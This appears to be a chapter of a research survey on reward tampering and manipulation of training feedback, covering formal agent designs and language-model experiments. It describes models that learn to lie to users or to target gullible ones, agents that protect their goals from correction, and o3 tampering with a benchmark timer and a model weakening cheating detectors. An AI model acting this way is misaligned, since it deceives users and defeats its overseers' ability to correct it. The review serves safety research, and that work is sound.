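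Shortening the planning horizon does not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider people with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be reversed. They prove that if the average long-run reward after the change is higher than anything the system could achieve without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. A short horizon removes this incentive but creates others. For example, clickbait raises engagement now and reduces trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

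Under the 2016 theorem, whether the agent may convert Bob depends on what u\* means. If u\* stands for his original preferences, and C is set accordingly, his later approval is a delusion, and because it is predictable, the CP rule forbids the conversion. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule forbids talking him out of it. If the state instead includes Bob's preferences, and u\*(s) is his evaluation in the state he ends up in, his approval after the conversion is correct by definition. For an agent that knows this, B and C agree, so converting him is CP and also the best action available. The theorem holds in both cases. As Carroll and colleagues point out, adding θ to the state does not settle whose evaluation should count. The 2017 model defines true reward by the designers' intentions, which leaves the same decision to them.

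Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all the reward functions and how they change, and that it can always do nothing. Real systems would have to learn about the reward functions, and it is often unclear what doing nothing means. They argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even then. Their model also can't directly express a preference about one's own preferences, such as Bob's wish not to become a person who enjoys conspiracy theories.

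*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes up the argument and distinguishes two kinds of preference change. In the first, people learn what they wanted all along, so an AI system can still aim for a fixed target, their informed preferences. This would cover the owner who finds out that the paint is toxic. In the second, preferences change through drift, choice or transformation, and the new ones are no better informed than the old. Serving whatever the person currently wants risks manipulating them, and avoiding that requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate change.

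*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence instead. Designers choose a baseline policy, such as a human tutor for a tutoring system, and measure how far the person's expected preferences under the system differ from those under the baseline. One limit applies to the shift in a single step and another to the total over time. With both limits at zero, this is close to the constrained objective in the table. Higher limits allow teaching and therapy.

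The limits would stop a system from converting Bob overnight, but they have a gap similar to the one in the CP rule because the measure compares *expected* preferences. Suppose a person is neutral on some question under the baseline, and the system is equally likely to push them to either extreme. Their expected position is still neutral, so the measured influence is zero even though the system is certain to radicalise them. Comparing the full range of outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do when they define influence, would detect this.

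### Do models learn to mislead the people who rate them?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn when their reward is a user's approval. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to refuse harmful requests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected the highest- and lowest-rated conversations and trained the model towards the former and away from the latter. They used four settings:

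| Setting | Why users give false approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a trip | They can't see that the booking tool has failed | To say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Talking about a personal problem | They want encouragement | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Advice on a risky choice | They enjoy the result at first and rate later replies higher | To leave out the dangers |
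| Political questions | They like agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The booking assistant interferes with what the teacher observes, like the agent that staged a grasp. The others exploit or change the teacher's judgment. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued, although the model found it only through random variation in its own replies. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour.

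In a second experiment on personal problems, most of the simulated users approved only of good advice. The rest, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, approved of harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. It did this even without being told that they were gullible.

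One would expect a reward maximiser to behave this way in a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. The user's description is part of the state, K inflates the reward for a few users, and the model can tell which users they are. Those users were therefore not safe just because few states were corrupt, much as two corrupt states were enough to make the 2017 agents fail.

All of this happened even though the training conversations lasted only one or two turns. The model had little opportunity to plan ahead, but a lie about a booking earns approval immediately. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour.

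They tried mixing in standard safety training data, which had little effect on the harmful behaviour even when it made up 75 percent of the total. They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully, which often helped but did not remove the incentive. In the booking task, the model stopped lying and instead asked users whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained.

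Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reliably detect the change either. The models often scored no worse after training than before, and when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all. Adding safety data improved the scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place, so developers who relied on the scores might have thought they had solved the problem.

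Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They caution that this text may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply. If it does, a teacher who asked the model to explain its reply would receive another piece of misleading evidence.

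The study's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users approve of harmful replies, and they call the feedback in the risky-choice setting unrealistic. The study shows that training will find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are. The researchers argue that a small minority would be enough, and the result with 2 percent supports this.

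At about the same time, Wen and colleagues studied real people, using paid raters instead of users, on factual and programming questions. As Williams and colleagues describe it, training on human feedback led models to mislead the raters into giving incorrect feedback, and to convince people that wrong answers were right. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than paid raters. A model normally has no information about the rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves during a conversation.

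## Designs that remove the incentive to corrupt training data

A language model trained on its users' approval can raise its score by misleading them, and filtering the training data does not remove that incentive. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter looked for designs in which the agent gains nothing by misleading its teacher. Their agents learn through a reward predictor, and the designs differ mainly in which of the teacher's data the predictor uses when it scores a plan.

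All the designs begin with the same change to the agent. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the reward signal it expects to receive,

Σ γᵏ · rₖ,

where rₖ is the reward at step k and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agents in the 2018 report instead simulate what would happen under a plan and score the simulation with the reward function they have now:

Σ γᵏ · Rₜ(hₖ).

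Here t is the present time and hₖ is the simulated history up to step k. If an agent plans to break into its predictor and fix the output at the maximum, the first sum goes up but the second doesn't, because Rₜ is the reward function from before the break-in. To use the second sum, the agent needs an explicit model of the world. Everitt and Hutter saw no way to use it with model-free agents, which only learn how much reward each action tends to bring and so don't separate what will happen from how good it is.

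The change protects the predictor and the reward signal. It does not protect the data from which the predictor learns.

### Direct and indirect incentives

Everitt and Hutter isolate the motive that worried them by comparing two plans that lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, whatever the true reward function is. The plans differ only in the data that reaches the predictor. An agent has a direct data corruption incentive if it values the two plans differently, and an indirect one if it prefers a corrupting plan for any other reason.

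The robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils acts on a direct incentive to corrupt its training data if it falsely submits "paper clips" in its supervisor's name so that paper clips will count for more. But the paper clip press might also shake the feedback terminal, making it record "paper clips" whatever the supervisor types. A robot that starts the press because its predictor already favours paper clips would then produce a false answer without aiming to, and the next day the predictor would favour paper clips even more.

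Everitt and Hutter consider an indirect incentive dangerous mainly when it reinforces itself like this. Otherwise the agent will eventually switch to a plan that leaves the data alone, and the teacher can then correct it. Decoupled feedback helps break the loop, because reports the robot receives while the press is off contradict the false ones. It can still fail, because an action might overwrite so much of the earlier data that the true reports no longer matter.

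### Five ways to score a plan

Suppose the robot can make either ten paper clips or four pencils. Its supervisor wants only one of these products, and each unit of it is worth 1. The predictor and the robot's own model of the world both assign a probability of 0.2 to the supervisor wanting paper clips and 0.8 to pencils. Before starting work, the robot can do nothing, ask the supervisor (who answers truthfully), or forge the answer "paper clips". Under its current beliefs, the expected value of making paper clips is 10 · 0.2 = 2, and that of making pencils is 4 · 0.8 = 3.2.

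| What scores the plan | No question | Honest question | Forged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present predictor; robot assumes its goal will stay the same | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Present predictor; robot foresees that its goal may change | 3.2 | 2.96 | 2 |
| Future predictor, which believes every answer | 3.2 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Predictor trained under a default policy that asks | 3.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Integrated Bayesian learner | 3.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
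| Future predictor with a corruption test | 3.2 | 5.2 | not allowed |

Write h for the simulated actions and observations, D for the data received so far and D′ for the data that the plan would bring. The simplest design scores a plan with the present predictor,

RP(h | D).

D′ does not appear, so forged data cannot raise the score. Everitt and Hutter proved that this agent has no direct incentive to corrupt data as long as it plans as if it will always pursue its present goal. But it has no reason to ask questions, even though asking would raise the expected number of useful items from 3.2 to 5.2. It may steal something even though it knows that people will object, because the predictor has not yet learned this. Because its goal shifts with every new piece of data, it may also keep abandoning its plans.

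In the second row, the robot foresees these shifts. With probability 0.2 the supervisor will answer "paper clips", and the robot will then spend the day making things that its present predictor values at 2 instead of 3.2. Asking is therefore worth 0.2 · 2 + 0.8 · 3.2 = 2.96, which is less than 3.2, so the robot would rather not ask. If the supervisor were about to answer anyway, the robot would have a reason to stop them. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent might incapacitate the people who supply its data, and they advise against combining such foresight with the present predictor.

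Scoring plans with the future predictor,

RP(h | D, D′),

fixes this. The agent plans for its own learning, so it values the honest question at 0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · 4 = 5.2 and does not resist being taught. If the predictor believes every answer, however, the forged one is worth 10. The robot would make ten paper clips, of which on average only two would be useful.

The default-policy design scores plans with data that the agent cannot influence:

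Σ P(D̃ | default policy) · RP(h | D̃).

D̃ is the data that the predictor would have received if the agent had followed some fixed policy, and P is the agent's estimate of D̃ given everything it has seen. If the fixed policy is to ask the supervisor, the robot can learn what the supervisor would have said from a real answer but not from a forged one, so it asks. Any kind of predictor will work, because only the agent has to reason about what would have happened.

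This agent has to simulate two courses of events for each plan, and its behavior depends heavily on the default policy. If the default is to stand in a corner, D̃ contains no answer about paper clips, and the robot makes pencils even after the supervisor has told it not to. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy that seeks knowledge or acts at random, together with decoupled data, so that the predictor can also learn about situations the default policy never reaches.

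An integrated Bayesian learner has no separate predictor. It uses one set of beliefs, B, both to predict the data and to interpret it:

Σ B(R | h, D, D′) · R(h),

where the sum runs over the candidate reward functions R. The robot knows that it wrote the forged answer itself, so it learns nothing from it. This agent also plans consistently over time, but full Bayesian reasoning is usually too expensive to compute, and engineers prefer to build systems from separate parts. Its beliefs also have to recognise corrupt data. If the data is only a reward signal, the impossibility results of 2017 still apply.

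The last design keeps a separate, possibly naive predictor with its own beliefs C, and restricts the agent's plans, as the consistency constraint did in 2016. A plan passes the corruption test if, for every candidate R,

Σ B(h, D′ | plan) · C(R | D, D′) = C(R | D).

The left side is the agent's expectation of the predictor's later belief, and the right side is the predictor's current belief. The honest question passes because the expected belief in paper clips is 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0 = 0.2. The forged answer fails because it would raise the expected belief to 1.

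This formula, from the report's main text, averages over everything the agent might observe. The proof in the appendix uses a stricter condition, which must hold separately for each sequence of actions and observations. The averaged version has the same loophole that states X and Y exposed in the 2016 model.

Everitt and Hutter also worry that sometimes no plan will pass the rule against tampering. Suppose the robot has overheard that the supervisor wants pencils, the predictor hasn't learned this, and the supervisor is about to send an answer. Letting the message through is certain to raise the predictor's belief that the supervisor wants pencils from 0.8 to 1, so every honest plan fails. If the robot can tamper by cutting the connection, only that plan passes, because a predictor that receives nothing keeps its beliefs. They suggest comparing the expected belief with the belief expected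 under a default policy instead. If the default is to wait for the message, letting it through passes and cutting the connection fails.

### Why an agent may protect its goal

The robot that avoids its supervisor's question does so because it judges its future behaviour by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had analysed this kind of reasoning in the companion to the value reinforcement learning paper. They assume that the agent can rewrite its policy or its utility function at every step, and they distinguish three agents:

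| Agent | Goal by which it judges the future | Who it assumes will act in the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Itself, unchanged | Gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Itself, unchanged | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Itself, as modified | Makes only harmless changes |

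Their example is a chess program that sends its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent sends the command, since no policy can score higher than one that gets full utility at every step. After that it may play any move, or care only about staying switched on. The ignorant agent gains nothing from the command but sees no harm in it, because it believes it will keep playing good chess afterwards, so it could break itself by accident.

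The realistic agent predicts that a program with nothing to gain from winning will play badly. Playing badly would be a loss under the agent's present goal, so it does not send the command. The general proof uses the same idea. If the agent installed a policy that would act worse by its present goal after some possible observation, its expected utility would be lower than if it kept its old policy. An optimal agent therefore never installs such a policy, and the same argument applies at every later step.

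Hibbard had shown that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict improvement before doing so. The 2016 theorem drops this requirement, so it holds however the agent breaks ties. This matters because the ignorant agent also has optimal policies that leave it unmodified, along with others that modify it.

The theorem does not rule out the agent hacking the chessboard program so that it reports a win, because that changes the utility function's input, not the function itself. The theorem also applies when the utility function is badly specified, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will then resist designers who try to correct the function. If such an agent's utility function changes as it learns, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that does not learn.

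In the 2018 designs, the agent can avoid this conflict if its goal already includes what it will learn. A realistic robot with the future predictor welcomes the supervisor's answer, but it still has a reason to protect the predictor, including any mistakes the designers built into it. An agent that ignores changes to its goal lets people fix such mistakes, but it also won't stop a hacker from changing the goal. If it has built helper robots, correcting its own goal does not correct theirs.

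### Riggable and influenceable learning

The designs take the predictor as given and address how the agent should use it. Armstrong and colleagues instead asked which ways of learning a reward function an agent can manipulate. They described a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h.

A process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same under every policy. Otherwise it is riggable. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function is a fact about the environment. More exactly, each possible environment μ must come with its own probabilities P(R | μ), such that

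P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The agent can then learn which environment it is in, but it cannot change what that environment implies about its goal.

Their example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor can satisfy either definition, or neither. The child accepts the first answer it gets, and the outcome depends on what it expects its parents to say:

| What the child expects | The learning process is |
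|---|---|
| Both parents give the same answer, equally likely to be either | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Riggable |

In the middle case, asking either parent leads to each career half the time, so the child cannot make one career more likely by choosing whom to ask. Yet no fact about the world settles which career is right. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would make the child certain that banking is correct, and asking the father would make it certain that medicine is. No fact could support both conclusions, because the world is the same whichever parent the child asks.

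Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The main theorem is a partial converse. If the set of environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function after every history. Two processes with the same average reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour.

If a learning process is uninfluenceable, the goal is outside the agent's control, but it may still be the wrong goal. For the child with independent parents, if both would answer "banker", the construction makes the correct reward function one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's, which nobody proposed as a goal. The chess player that swaps its goal before the coin toss, so that it can lose on purpose, also has an unriggable learning process, so by the theorem its behaviour is optimal under some uninfluenceable process too.

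Riggable processes can lead to behaviour that is bad by every goal the agent might have. For example, the agent walked to the mother for a predictable answer even though both reward functions favoured going straight to the money. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to give up reward with certainty in this way. Every riggable process does lead to such a loss after some relabelling, which replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves averages.

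Their remedy is the same as the default-policy design. They compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. If someone wrote the function an hour ago, the agent cannot affect it. If someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the instruction refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write its own, but doing so gives it no information about the goal.

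They tested the remedy on the grid with the two parents, using "ask the mother" as the default policy and treating her answer as correct. With independent parents, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It scored 5.2 by its own estimate but 2.45 by the mother's answers. The agent with the remedy walked further to ask the mother and scored 5.0.

The drawback is that designers have to decide a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. An uninfluenceable process may also need definitions of "parent" and "asking".

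### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) replaced the 2018 report and shows which assumptions each design needs. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximises and circles are everything else. Arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

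Two rules determine which incentives a diagram allows. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of the agent's decisions through that variable to a reward. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through another of the agent's own decisions, the only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. A diagram can therefore only rule incentives out, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

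The paper distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the program that computes reward, or the feedback that trains it, in a way that breaks the conditions under which people expect the program to become correct. It tampers with the inputs if it changes how the world appears to an otherwise intact reward function. For example, a self-driving car tampers with the inputs if it exploits a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination.

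Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with the reward function on a small grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. Passing the user's tile corrects the reward function, and stepping on two other tiles changes the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to their maximum and collects everything. An agent that scores plans with its present reward function leaves the two tiles alone. This agent avoids the user if it predicts changes to its goal, and neither avoids nor seeks out the user if it ignores those changes. An integrated Bayesian learner that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible.

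The results for agents that use their present reward function depend on assumptions that the earlier work had left partly implicit:

- The reward function is *private*: it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent might change its goal in order to convince others that it will cooperate.
- It is *state-based*: the reward for a situation does not depend on which reward function is installed at the time.
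- It is *uninformative*: changes to it reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise an agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

An agent that ignores future changes to its goal needs only the first two. Under all three, an agent that foresees changes has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it.

The integrated Bayesian learner needs similar assumptions about the user's data, and its guarantee is weaker. The agent has no reason to falsify the data, but it has a reason to make the data more informative, and might interrogate the user by force to do so. Designers also have to specify how the user's data depends on what the user wants, because the agent never observes the true reward and so cannot learn this from experience. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The default-policy agent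 can learn how the user's updates work, but it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the default policy.

The 2021 paper proposes an agent that plans for what it will learn but ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process itself. If that process goes wrong, the designers can replace it, and the agent has no reason to resist.

None of this prevents the agent from tampering with its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only nearby tiles and can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera. One answer is to let the reward depend on everything the agent has done and seen. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, the reward function can reward only that policy, so the agent can't gain reward by cheating. The paper concedes that programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

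The other answer develops Hibbard's proposal, in which the reward function evaluates the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera image. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures will not believe that it has more diamonds. It might want to alter the model that produces its beliefs, but it has no motive to do so if it plans as if the model will stay the same, the model is private, and the reward function is fixed. The reward function still has to interpret the beliefs correctly, which is the same difficulty that Hibbard's utility agent faced when it had to find John Smith's health in a learned model. The observations also have to reveal progress on the task at least some of the time.

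The paper defines its agents by what they maximise, and it leaves practical, scalable training methods to later work. Its guarantees therefore apply to a trained network only if training produces an agent that maximises the intended quantity.

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce a system that wants reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. His argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network after each reward to make the actions that led to it more likely.

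Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computation led the robot to the bin. At that stage the computation probably concerned trash and bins, not the button, so training strengthens a tendency to tidy up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no reason to seize the button. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer tidies up. The realistic chess agent uses the same reasoning when it declines to change its goal.

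Turner rejects the common argument that training must produce systems that seek reward because it selects for high reward. In Turner's view, training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who also care about other things. Mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy don't settle the matter, because they assume that the agent explores every option sufficiently, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

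Turner concedes that AIXI is a reward maximiser and would wirehead. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real system that approaches AIXI as its training improves. If he is right, the 2016 and 2017 theorems about reward maximisers describe agents that ordinary training rarely produces.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a different conclusion about a different kind of agent, one that forms hypotheses about its goal and plans to achieve it in an environment it has to learn about. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward.

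As long as nobody interferes, the agent can explain every reward in two ways. Its goal is either to raise the number on the box or to raise the number that reaches the camera. If the agent holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, the reward is 1, which fits only the camera explanation. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward itself was the goal. The 2016 model had the same problem with utility functions that value the observed reward.

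The two arguments are more compatible than their conclusions. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that works out what its reward depends on and acts accordingly. Turner doubts that training produces such an agent. His case is strongest for a network that starts with no concept of reward, such as the robot with the trash. It is weaker for a language model, because the text it learns from before reinforcement learning discusses reward and AI systems that seek it. Such a model may already produce thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Turner's argument also does not directly apply to programs that plan by searching explicitly for high predicted reward.

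### Tampering by language models

Experiments on language models are relevant to this dispute only if they distinguish tampering with the reward process from cheating on a task. A model that writes a program to print the expected test answers has cheated, but the scoring still works as designed. Under the 2021 paper's definitions, this is gaming a badly specified reward function, not tampering.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested whether models progress from sycophancy to tampering with their own reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct, from flattery to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave it a task in which it could easily edit the code that computed its reward, which it had never been trained to do. It edited the code in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.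 Tampering can therefore emerge without direct training, but it was rare even in a model that had been trained to misbehave.

By 2025, models in ordinary use were often cheating on programming tasks, and some of this came close to tampering. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had interfered with the timing of a program it was supposed to speed up, and had also returned an answer that the scoring code had already computed. Interfering with the timer tampers with the inputs, since the scoring rule stays the same but receives a false time. Returning the stored answer is closer to cheating. Both happened in evaluations, where the score was not used to train the model.

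In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, for example by ending the test program early with a code that signalled success. When they later asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it sometimes weakened the software.

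None of these experiments establishes that a model wanted reward for its own sake. A model that ends a test early may be seeking the reward, trying to look successful, or repeating something that worked before. Its written reasoning doesn't show which, since "to get a higher reward" can simply mean "to do well". Turner's definition suggests testing this more directly by offering the model a choice between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task.

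The motive may matter less for the model's training data than it seems. If Turner is right that training only strengthens whatever preceded a reward, a model that receives a false reward after accidentally ending a test early becomes more likely to do it again. This is an indirect incentive, the same loop as in the paper clip press. The five designs do not remove it, although decoupled feedback can weaken it.
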